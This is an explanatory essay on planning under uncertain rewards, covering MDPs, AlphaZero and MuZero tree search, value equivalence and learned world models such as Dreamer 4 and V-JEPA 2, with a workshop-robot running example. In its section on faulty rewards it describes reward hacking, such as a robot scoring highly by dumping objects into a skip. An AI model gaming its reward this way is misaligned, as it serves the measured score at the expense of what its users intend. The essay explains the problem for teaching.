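# Planning with uncertain rewards in open-ended environments

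## What a planner needs and what a board game supplies

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing an action by predicting what would follow from it and scoring the result. At every turn, a chess program tries out moves on an internal copy of the board, follows each line some way ahead and plays the move that scores best. The rules of chess determine what every move leads to and who has won. A household robot told by its owner to "make this workshop safe and tidy" also has to predict and score, but nobody has written down how solvents, extension leads and half-glued chairs behave, and the instruction doesn't specify what counts as success.

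The vocabulary for both problems comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system learns from the consequences of its actions. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

### The formal problem

The agent is the system that observes and chooses, which here is the software that runs the workshop robot. Its environment is everything it cannot change at will. Sutton and Barto include a robot's motors and sensors in the environment. They also include the calculation of its reward, even when that calculation runs inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to rewrite it.

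A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where each tool lies, whether the saw has power, and what each can contains. Unplugging the saw is an action. A reward is a number that measures how good a step or an outcome is, such as +1 for each tool back on its hook and −50 for a spilled can of solvent. A Markov decision process (MDP) specifies, for every combination of these, the probability p(s′, r | s, a) that action a in state s leads to the next state s′ and brings reward r. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, so if a chair leg came out of the clamp ten minutes ago and the glue is still wet, the state has to include the wetness.

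The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of its later rewards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

G_t is the return from time t onwards, R_{t+1} is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each later reward a little more. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1−γ). This number is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, so if one step in the workshop lasts a minute, an accident next week has almost no effect on the return.

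A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. "Cut the power to anything with a blade before touching it" is a piece of one. A value function estimates the return to be expected from a state onwards, and the best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl(r + \gamma\, v_*(s')\bigr)$$

The left side is the value of state s under the best possible policy. The bracket on the right is the reward r for the current step plus the discounted value of the next state s′. The sum averages this over all possible outcomes of an action, and max selects the action with the highest average.

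For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and a can of solvent is next to the heater. Sweeping the floor gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 5, so its value is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Moving the can gives no immediate reward. It leads to a state worth 8 90% of the time, and to a spill and a state worth 2 the other 10%, so its value is 0.9 × (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) = 6.66. The planner therefore moves the can first, because that has the higher value.

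An agent that had the true values would never need to look more than one step ahead, but computing them exactly relies on three assumptions that Sutton and Barto call "rarely true in practice": accurate knowledge of how the environment behaves, enough computing power, and states with the Markov property. Backgammon meets all but the second. It has about 10^20 states, and solving its Bellman equation would have taken the fastest computers of 2018 thousands of years. Game programs use approximations instead, which improve with faster machines. The workshop meets none of the three assumptions, and a faster machine would not provide the missing knowledge of how the environment behaves.

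Part of that knowledge is about the current state of the world. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds such models, describes the state as complete in principle but never directly visible to an agent inside the world, which receives only observations such as camera frames. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP with this restriction. Its agent plans from a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Suppose an unlabelled can is equally likely to hold solvent or water, and a sensor reacts to solvent 80% of the time and to water 10% of the time. If the sensor reacts, Bayes' rule raises the probability of solvent to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%.

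But someone had to supply the 80, the 10, and the assumption that the can holds one of two liquids. Sutton and Barto point out that exact updating of this kind requires complete knowledge of how the environment works. They advise against it as a general approach to artificial intelligence because its assumptions and computing requirements scale poorly.

### What the rules of a game provide

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists precisely what the program started from, though it has a reputation for starting from nothing. The list is a good inventory of what a game gives its player.

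The main thing a board game supplies is an exact simulator. The program knows the rules perfectly and uses them to compute the exact position after any sequence of moves, without playing them. In training it ran 800 simulations for every move it played. The workshop robot has only a model that someone guessed or that a learning program fitted to data. Pulling one plank out of a stack may leave the stack standing or bring it down, depending on weights and friction that nobody has measured.

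A game also comes with a finite list of moves. Go has 362 (one for each point of the board, plus passing), and the program's encoding of chess has 4,672, with illegal moves given a probability of zero. The workshop has no such list. An action there might be turning one joint by two degrees, putting the chisels away or phoning the owner, and the designer has to choose the level of detail. Sutton and Barto call such choices "more art than science". A search can't find an action the designer left out, such as asking whether anyone still wants the chair.

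A board game ends with a score that a computer can work out: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. This score is always correct, because the rules define what winning is. For the workshop, one might use a program that rates photographs for tidiness, or the owner's opinion at the end of the day, but both can be wrong. For example, the program might give a high rating to a photograph of neat shelves that doesn't show the frayed cable behind them.

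Board games also end. Silver and colleagues ensured this by stopping overlong games, counting chess and shogi as draws and scoring Go by a fixed procedure. A workshop gets dirty again after it is cleaned, so looking after it is what reinforcement learning calls a continuing task. For such a task, the designer usually has to pick a discount factor, which determines how much an accident next year counts in a decision today.

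When a game ends, the program can start a new one, and it can do this any number of times. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go, and losing a game used up only computing time. The robot has only one workshop, which it can't reset. If it wipes a varnished table with the wrong solvent, it ruins the varnish, and some of its other possible mistakes would do worse permanent damage.

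Lastly, a board game's rules stay fixed. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's generality lies in its method, which its makers ran separately for each of three games. That was enough because the rules don't change during a game. In a workshop, the owner may buy a laser cutter or start bringing a small child along on Saturdays, and the planner's earlier experience then becomes misleading.

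Formal mathematics also meets these conditions. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by learning from constant interaction with a formal proving system, as TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* recounts. A proof checker has exact rules and gives reliable verdicts, and a failed proof does no damage, so for a planner it is much more like Go than like a workshop. In an essay that Antonelli (2025) excerpts in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton write that earlier game-playing agents mastered "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards" but did not cross over to reality.

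### Chance, hidden cards and open-endedness

Luck and missing information don't by themselves explain the difficulty, because games have plenty of both. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that reached grandmaster level, planned around dice by using the known probabilities of each roll. Poker programs have beaten leading professionals at no-limit hold'em, where each player holds two cards that the others cannot see. Before any shared cards appear, an opponent in a two-player game has one of exactly 1,225 possible pairs. It is still difficult for a program to work out how the opponent's bets shift the odds among those pairs and to avoid giving away its own hand, but the list of pairs is complete because every card comes from a known deck.

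An open-ended environment has no complete list of rules, possible actions or goals. A closed environment can still be very large, as Go is, with far more positions than any computer could store. It can also contain hidden information, which a planner can handle with a belief over candidate states as long as the true state is among them. In the workshop, however, the unlabelled can may contain something that nobody has listed.

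A designer can always turn an open-ended problem into an MDP by specifying a fixed set of objects and actions and a scoring rule, such as forty objects and twelve actions. Much useful robotics works this way, but the resulting plan is only guaranteed to be optimal for the problem as specified. World Labs reported in June 2026 that almost all the impressive robot demonstrations of the previous two years took place in heavily constrained laboratory setups, with few kinds of object and short tasks, and that none had been validated at the complexity or duration required for real deployment. The company sells world models and so has a commercial interest in describing this gap, but its account fits what we would expect from the list of conditions.

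### Three faults of a reward

The correct score is perhaps the hardest to replace of all the things a game supplies. A reward can be faulty in three ways, which need different remedies.

A reward is uncertain when the agent doesn't know which of several candidate reward functions is correct. In a workshop, "safe" might mean safe for the cabinetmaker who works there every day, in which case the chisels belong on an open rack, or safe for a visiting child, in which case they belong in a locked cupboard. An MDP already allows for random rewards, such as the payoff of a bet on a fair die, but the agent can average over those because it knows the odds. Here the agent doesn't know which scoring rule applies, and inspecting the shelves more closely won't tell it. Watching the owner is of limited help because, as Sutton and Barto note, the same behaviour can be optimal under many different rewards.

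A delayed reward comes long after the actions that earned it. Chess has a mild version of this problem. The natural reward is zero until the game ends, so a good twelfth move earns nothing when the program plays it. AlphaZero uses the final result as the training target for the positions that led up to it, and the noise in those results averages out over millions of games. In the workshop, the payoff for screwing a shelf to the wall is preventing an injury that might have happened years later, and the planner doesn't have millions of workshops to average over.

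A badly specified reward scores the wrong thing. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, which might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. In the workshop, a robot rewarded for every object off the floor can get the maximum reward by throwing everything into a skip. Scoring higher on the given reward while doing worse on the intended one is called reward hacking. A badly specified reward can also look like a failure to learn. In one exercise in the textbook, a robot in a maze receives +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and shows no improvement however long it trains. Every escape scores 1 regardless of the number of steps, so the reward doesn't favour speed. A reward of −1 for each step spent in the maze fixes this.

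A reward can have one of these faults without the others. The count of objects on the floor is certain and immediate, but it measures the wrong thing. "No injuries in the next five years" may be exactly what the owner wants, but the agent would wait years for the result. Fixing one fault can also cause another. When rewards are rare, designers are tempted to add rewards for intermediate steps, and Sutton and Barto warn that the agent may then collect these without ever reaching the goal. They prefer to leave the reward unchanged and give the agent a rough initial guess at the value function, which later experience can correct.

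However, a gap between the agent's reward and the designer's goal is not always a mistake. An agent with limited senses and little time to learn sometimes gets closer to that goal by pursuing a different one. The textbook compares this to taste. Animals cannot measure the nutritional value of food, but they evolved a liking for certain flavours, which worked well enough in the environment where it arose.

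### Planning at the moment of acting and planning in advance

A planner can use its predictions either when it has to act or beforehand. Decision-time planning starts from the current state, simulates what might follow, picks an action and usually discards the calculations. Background planning uses simulated experience to improve a policy or a value function across many states, so that the agent can later act without searching. According to Sutton and Barto, the choice depends largely on the time available. A chess program may have minutes to search for a move, but an agent that must respond at once is better off with a policy it has already computed.

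Decision-time and background planning also fail differently. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) describe decision-time methods as often quick to adapt to new situations but sometimes inadequate when rewards are rare and the task requires long chains of reasoning. Background methods often need less real experience than methods that learn without a model, but they tend to break down in situations unlike those they trained on.

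Many strong programs combine the two, which makes it hard to tell where the benefit comes from. Hamrick and colleagues tested reduced versions of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model, on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots and Go on a small board. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the full program scores 100, a version that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7. Using deep search only to compute what the policy should learn raised the median to 68.5, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7. Planning helped mostly during training. Planning alone did not make the program's skill generalize to strongly unfamiliar situations.

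When the workshop's owner mentions that a child will be visiting, a decision-time planner can search again using the new scoring rule, while a trained policy may keep following the old rule until someone retrains it. But if a can is already sliding off the shelf, the planner has no time to search.

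## Tree search with exact rules and with learned rules

AlphaZero plans during both training and play, using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to choose each move. MCTS builds a tree of possible futures and spends most of its simulations on the promising branches. During training, AlphaZero's neural network learns from the results of these searches. The search uses the exact rules of the game at every step. MuZero runs nearly the same search with rules it has learned, so comparing the two programs shows how much a planner loses when it has to learn the rules.

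### One simulation in AlphaZero

The tree starts from the current position, called the root. Every node below it is a later position, and every branch is a move. AlphaZero's network takes a position s and outputs a prior P(s, a) and a value. The prior is a probability for each move a, which serves as a first guess at the moves worth examining. The value is an estimate of the game's result. For each move in the tree, the program also stores a visit count N(s, a), the number of simulations that have gone through that move, and Q(s, a), the mean of the values they returned.

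A simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score under a formula called pUCT:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q favours moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior, shrinks as a move collects visits, and grows slowly while the program visits other moves. The number c sets the weight of the bonus. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, sets c to 1.25 plus a logarithmic term that raises it to only 1.29 after 800 visits.

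Selection continues until the path leaves the tree. The program then expands the tree by applying the rules to compute the new position and adding it as a node. The network evaluates this position by computing a prior and a value. Earlier MCTS programs usually got the value by playing random moves from there. If the game is over, the program uses the true result instead of the network's value. Finally, in the backup, the program averages the new value into the mean Q of every move along the path and adds one to each move's visit count. At the opponent's positions, it selects moves from the opponent's point of view, so a value of 0.7 for one player counts as 0.3 for the other.

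Suppose a position has three moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, c is 1.25, and an untried move has a Q of 0. Before the first simulation all three scores are zero, so we let the program break the tie by choosing A, the move with the highest prior.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move selected | Value returned | New Q of that move |
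|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.13 | A | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.18 | A | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.22 | B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.08 | 0.25 | B | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.28 | B | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.31 | B | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.33 | B | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The first three simulations go to A because of its prior, but the values they return keep falling. In the fourth, A scores 0.30 + 1.25 × 0.6 × √3/4 = 0.62 and B scores 0 + 1.25 × 0.3 × √3/1 = 0.65, so the program tries B and finds it better. After eight simulations, A has three visits, B has five and C has none. In a match, the program would play B, the most visited move.

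If A and B kept these averages, C would get its first visit only after about 35 simulations. This delay saves a lot of work when the prior is right about C, but it can make the search miss C when C is the winning move. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root so that it sometimes tries such moves early.

Averaging matters because the network's values contain errors. Traditional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and carries the evaluation of a single position up to the root, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. In MCTS, as Silver and colleagues explain, such errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree. An error shared by every position in a branch would remain. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won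 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million.

### How searches become training targets

The eight simulations above turned priors of 60%, 30% and 10% into visit shares of 37.5%, 62.5% and 0%. AlphaZero treats these shares, written π, as a better policy than the prior that guided the search, and trains the network to reproduce them. It does so by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

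$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is the final result of the game (−1, 0 or +1), v and p are the network's value and prior for the position, and the last term discourages large network weights θ. If the program wins a game in which it gave this position a value of 0.2, the value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The policy term in the example is 0.94, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.66 if the prior matched the visit shares exactly. The updated network then guides the next searches, which produce better targets.

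This loop works as long as searching improves the policy. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) states that with exact values for every action, the improved policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, but with approximate values, a policy can score better in the search without being better in the real environment. AlphaZero has a safeguard against this because every game ends with a result that comes from the rules, and those results keep correcting its values.

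### MuZero's learned rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to compute the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero replaces all of this inside the tree with a learned model, which consists of three functions:

- The representation function h turns the recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t). A hidden state is just a list of numbers.
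- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f computes a prior and a value from a hidden state: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

The search starts from s⁰ and calls g wherever AlphaZero would apply the rules. Because video games give points during play, the backup adds up the discounted rewards that g predicts, and the program rescales Q to between 0 and 1 to keep it on a scale comparable to the exploration bonus. MuZero can simulate an illegal move deep in the tree or play on after checkmate, but the network learns to give very low probability to moves that never occur in its games and to keep predicting the same value once a game has ended.

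To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of real experience and feeds g the actions that it actually took, for K = 5 steps. It compares the predictions at each step with what happened:

$$l_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Bigl[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Bigr] + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The three terms of the sum measure the errors in reward, value and policy. Here u is the reward MuZero received, and π is the share of visits each action received in its search at that step. The value target z is the final result in a board game, or the rewards of the next few steps plus the search's estimate of what follows in a video game. No term in the loss trains the hidden state to resemble a board or a screen.

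Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best program, which learned without a model. In Go, searching with learned rules worked as well as searching with a perfect simulator even at 10 seconds per move, although MuZero had trained with only about a tenth of a second per move. In Atari, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate than in Go.

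### Value equivalence

The theory of value equivalence explains why a model that ignores most of what is on the screen can still support good planning. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they yield the same Bellman updates. A Bellman update is the expected reward of one step plus the discounted value of the next state.

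Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, developed a looser version that concerns only the values of policies. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies Π if

$$\tilde v_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s)\quad\text{for every policy } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every state } s,$$

where the left side is the return that the model predicts for the policy and the right side is its true expected return. They proved that if this holds for all deterministic policies (those that pick one definite action in each state), then any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. For example, a model of the workshop might have the walls change colour at random every minute. If wall colour never affects the reward, the model can still value every policy correctly, and the planner loses nothing.

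This condition is hard to meet, however, because "all deterministic policies" includes policies that nobody has tried. Grimm and colleagues point out that leaving out even one policy can invalidate the result if that policy is the only optimal one. They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a measure of value-equivalence error. But MuZero computes that loss from actions it has taken, so a low loss is weak evidence that the model is accurate for a policy that acts very differently.

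More data of the same kind may not fully solve this. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MuZero's loss, as normally used, is uncalibrated, meaning that minimising it does not always recover the correct model and value function. The paper proposes corrections. It also finds that a model that predicts a single next state can be enough for accurate values, although learning calibrated probabilities over next states still has advantages. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies MuZero-style learning with provable guarantees in the much simpler case of linear systems with Gaussian noise and data from random actions.

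### How much the search contributes

MuZero's strength could come from its search, its model or its well-trained network. Experiments by Hamrick and colleagues help to separate these. Deep search raised the score whether they used it only to compute training targets or only to choose actions during training. Using it for both, without searching at test time, gave 90.3 on the scale where full MuZero scores 100. Search at test time added only the last 9.7 points, although it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the task is to swing a two-link pendulum upright.

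The searches didn't need to be deep either. Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree's depth to one, two, three or five steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. In most tasks the limit made little difference. Two steps were enough for reasonable performance even in Go on a 9×9 board and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. More simulations per move generally helped during training, but in many tasks too many hurt performance.

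They then gave the trained agents up to 625 simulations per move. The median score was 4.7 points lower than with the normal budget, possibly because errors in the model accumulated. When they replaced the learned model with an exact simulator, extra simulations improved the median by only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman was an exception, where the score more than doubled, but its simulator also gave the agent hidden information about when the ghosts would stop being edible. So for most of these tasks, exact rules would have added little to an agent that was already well trained.

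Breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior, failed most clearly. Its performance collapsed with the learned model and also with the exact simulator, where the value function was the only learned part of the search. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function is least accurate for actions that the policy rarely takes. MCTS mostly avoids those actions because their priors are low, whereas breadth-first search evaluates them all and picks the one with the highest estimate.

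Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same weakness in simulated robot control. They start with a simple case in which search fails even though the model and the values are perfect. At every step, an agent has ten actions, and all but one lead to a dead end. If the planner samples 1,000 random action sequences, its chance of finding a good one is 63% when the sequences are three steps long, but about one in ten million when they are ten steps long. Following the perfect value function one step at a time would have solved the task.

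Chang and colleagues added the same sampling-based search to two robot-control algorithms whose models were about equally accurate. The search improved one of them, TD-MPC2, on nearly all tasks and made the other, MR.Q, consistently worse. They traced the damage to overestimated values. The search picks actions that were rare in the value function's training, and tends to select those whose values are overestimated. To counter this, they trained several value functions and used the lowest estimate. Their algorithm improved on earlier methods across more than 50 tasks. This is good evidence that a better model alone would not fix search, although these methods sample sequences of continuous movements and do not build a tree.

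### Where the learned model is accurate

Several researchers have studied the hidden states in MuZero's model. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) compared the states that g predicts with those that h computes from the real observations at the same moments. The two sets occupied entirely different regions because nothing in the loss requires them to match. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained a decoder to turn hidden states back into pictures. In 9×9 Go and the board game Gomoku, the pictures were accurate for a few simulated steps and blurry after twenty. In three Atari games, small moving objects blurred sooner, and the ball in Breakout could be missing from the start. MuZero still played well, which Guei and colleagues attribute to planning that corrects the model's errors. However, very large search trees weakened its play.

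A model that only has to get values right may not need a sharp picture, so He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the values directly in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on Breakout. From many states, they compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned.

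For the agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily as the horizon approached the five or ten steps used in training. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had gathered its data. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error in its predicted reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave poor estimates for the better policies the same agent later learned. A planner needs accurate estimates for better policies to find them by searching.

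To see how this affects planning, they removed the value network and estimated the value of new nodes by simulating random actions in the model. They also ran the search with a uniform prior, which let it explore every action equally. With the uniform prior, planning with the learned model worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the trained prior, planning improved on the agent's policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

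Measurements in Cart Pole help explain the difference. A search guided by the prior stayed closer to familiar actions, and its simulated paths had smaller value errors. The prior in MuZero therefore saves simulations and also keeps the search where the model is accurate. This limits what the search can find, because the model is least reliable for unfamiliar plans, including any that are much better. He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies. Their tests in three small environments without randomness can't settle that, and the long searches in Go show that a learned model can sometimes support much more planning.

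### New levels and new tasks

All of these agents faced roughly the situations they had trained for. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested MuZero on Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates the levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels they had never seen. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), an agent that learned values without a model scored 0.36. Training the agent to learn a model as well, without planning with it, raised the score to 0.45. Full MuZero, which also plans, scored 0.50, so learning the model accounted for more of the gain than planning with it.

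Anand and colleagues then trained MuZero to make additional predictions. Reconstructing the screen image raised the score to 0.57, and predicting its own future hidden states raised it to 0.64. These gains suggest a practical problem with value equivalence. In principle a model can ignore everything that doesn't affect value, but it seems to learn too little from rewards alone about the things that do. The extra predictions barely helped when the agents had only 10 training levels, so they did not make up for a lack of variety.

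New rewards were harder for MuZero than new levels. In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts on the 10 tasks it had trained on and 26.5% on new ones. With 45 training tasks, the figures were 77.2% and 17.7%. The agent without planning did worse on the new tasks, succeeding in 6.8% of attempts after training on 10 tasks and 10.8% after training on 45. The test is hard because the agent isn't told the new reward function and has to discover the goal for itself. Anand and colleagues also suspect that value-equivalent models are poorly suited to new tasks, because training may emphasise the features that mattered for the old ones.

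This weakens one advantage of planning at the moment of acting. When the workshop's owner mentions that a child will visit, the planner can search again with a new scoring rule, but only if its model still contains the relevant facts. If shelf height never affected the old reward, a value-equivalent model may contain no information about which chisels a child could reach.

### What the learned model replaces

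Inside its search tree, MuZero uses a learned model in place of the exact simulator, the list of legal moves and the test for the end of a game. It still relies on the real game, much as AlphaZero did, for the legal moves at the root, a correct reward after each real action, and the chance to start again whenever it loses. Its Atari results took 20 billion frames of play per game, which is more than ten years at the usual 60 frames per second. A version that repeatedly searched its old experience used 200 million frames per game, or about five and a half weeks of play, and reached a median of 731% of the human score.

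The original MuZero also predicts a single outcome for each action, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that it doesn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. In the workshop, a robot built this way would still need someone to define its actions and supply a reward. It would also have to learn its model by trying actions, including some that ruin a varnished table.

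## World models learned from experience

MuZero learns its model by acting, and that model only has to predict rewards, values and policies. Other designs learn mainly from recordings and predict what the agent will observe next, or a compressed version of it. A workshop robot trained this way could learn that solvent ruins a varnished table without ruining one itself, provided that the recordings include an example.

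*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. An agent can use such a model for either decision-time or background planning.

### Training a policy inside imagined sequences

The Dreamer programs use their models in the background. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version, the first program to learn to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. The program learned its representations mostly by reconstructing its observations and much less from rewards, roughly the reverse of MuZero.

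*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It had no access to the game during training.

In the first of three training phases, Dreamer 4 learns to predict video. One network compresses each frame into a set of numbers. Another uses the past compressed frames and actions to predict the next frame, starting with random noise and cleaning it up in four passes. Each prediction becomes an input for the next, so small errors could build up over a long sequence. To make the model less sensitive to these errors, Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to the past frames.

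The second phase adds a reward predictor and a policy that imitates the players. The researchers used the recordings' labels for in-game events to define 20 tasks, each with a reward for success. Half of the training sequences show a player completing one of these tasks. The model learns to predict video only from the other half, a random sample of all play, because training on selected successes would make it predict success too often.

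In the third phase, the policy improves inside the model. Each imagined sequence starts from a recorded moment. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next frame, and this repeats for a number of steps. The reward predictor scores every step, and Dreamer 4 combines these scores with the estimates of a value function into a target for the return:

$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t\bigl((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\bigr)$$

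Here r_t is the predicted reward, v_t is the value estimate, and c_t is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the target gives to later imagined steps rather than the value estimate. At the last imagined step, the target equals the value estimate. Training makes an action more likely if its target is at least the value estimate and less likely otherwise. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation policy, and so to behaviour like that in the recordings.

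Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. A pretrained vision-language model fine-tuned to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Training inside the model also made the agent faster.

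However, the designers supplied the long-range plan. The discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play, but an experienced human needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond. A fixed list of prompts therefore gives the agent one intermediate task after another.

To test the model separately, Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall and riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to add large structures that the player had never built. But the new model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. In the workshop, a model like this could lose track of a can of solvent ten seconds after someone shut it in a cupboard.

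The model needed few recordings with action labels. With the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it gained 85% of the benefit of full labelling on one measure of picture accuracy and 100% on another. This is promising for robotics, because ordinary video is plentiful but rarely includes motor commands.

### Steering towards a goal in an abstract space

Generating video takes a lot of computation, and much of the output is unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It converts observations into a learned representation (a large set of numbers) and makes predictions within that representation, without generating images.

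Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model on more than a million hours of internet video. The model had to predict the representations of hidden patches of each clip from the visible patches. It could do this perfectly by giving every video the same representation, which would be useless. To prevent this, they computed the prediction targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder (the network that computes the representations) and didn't pass the training signal through that copy.

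The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video to learn how the arm's movements change the representation. The video had no labels for tasks, success or reward.

To give the robot a task, a person shows it a picture of the goal. The planner looks for the sequence of actions a₁ to a_T that minimises

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

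where z_k is the representation of the current camera image, s_k is the position of the arm and gripper, P is the predicted representation after the actions, and z_g is the representation of the goal picture. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. This distance does the work of a reward.

In the robot tests, the planner looked one action ahead. It sampled 800 candidate actions, predicted the result of each, and kept the ones that came closest to the goal. It then sampled new actions near those, for ten rounds in total. The robot carried out the chosen action, took a new picture and planned again.

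Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training video, with ten trials per task in each. The arm reached a target position every time. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of cup trials and 10% of box trials. Choosing an action took 16 seconds when planning in the abstract space, compared with four minutes when planning with video generated by another model, Cosmos. With Cosmos, the robot never completed a pick-and-place task.

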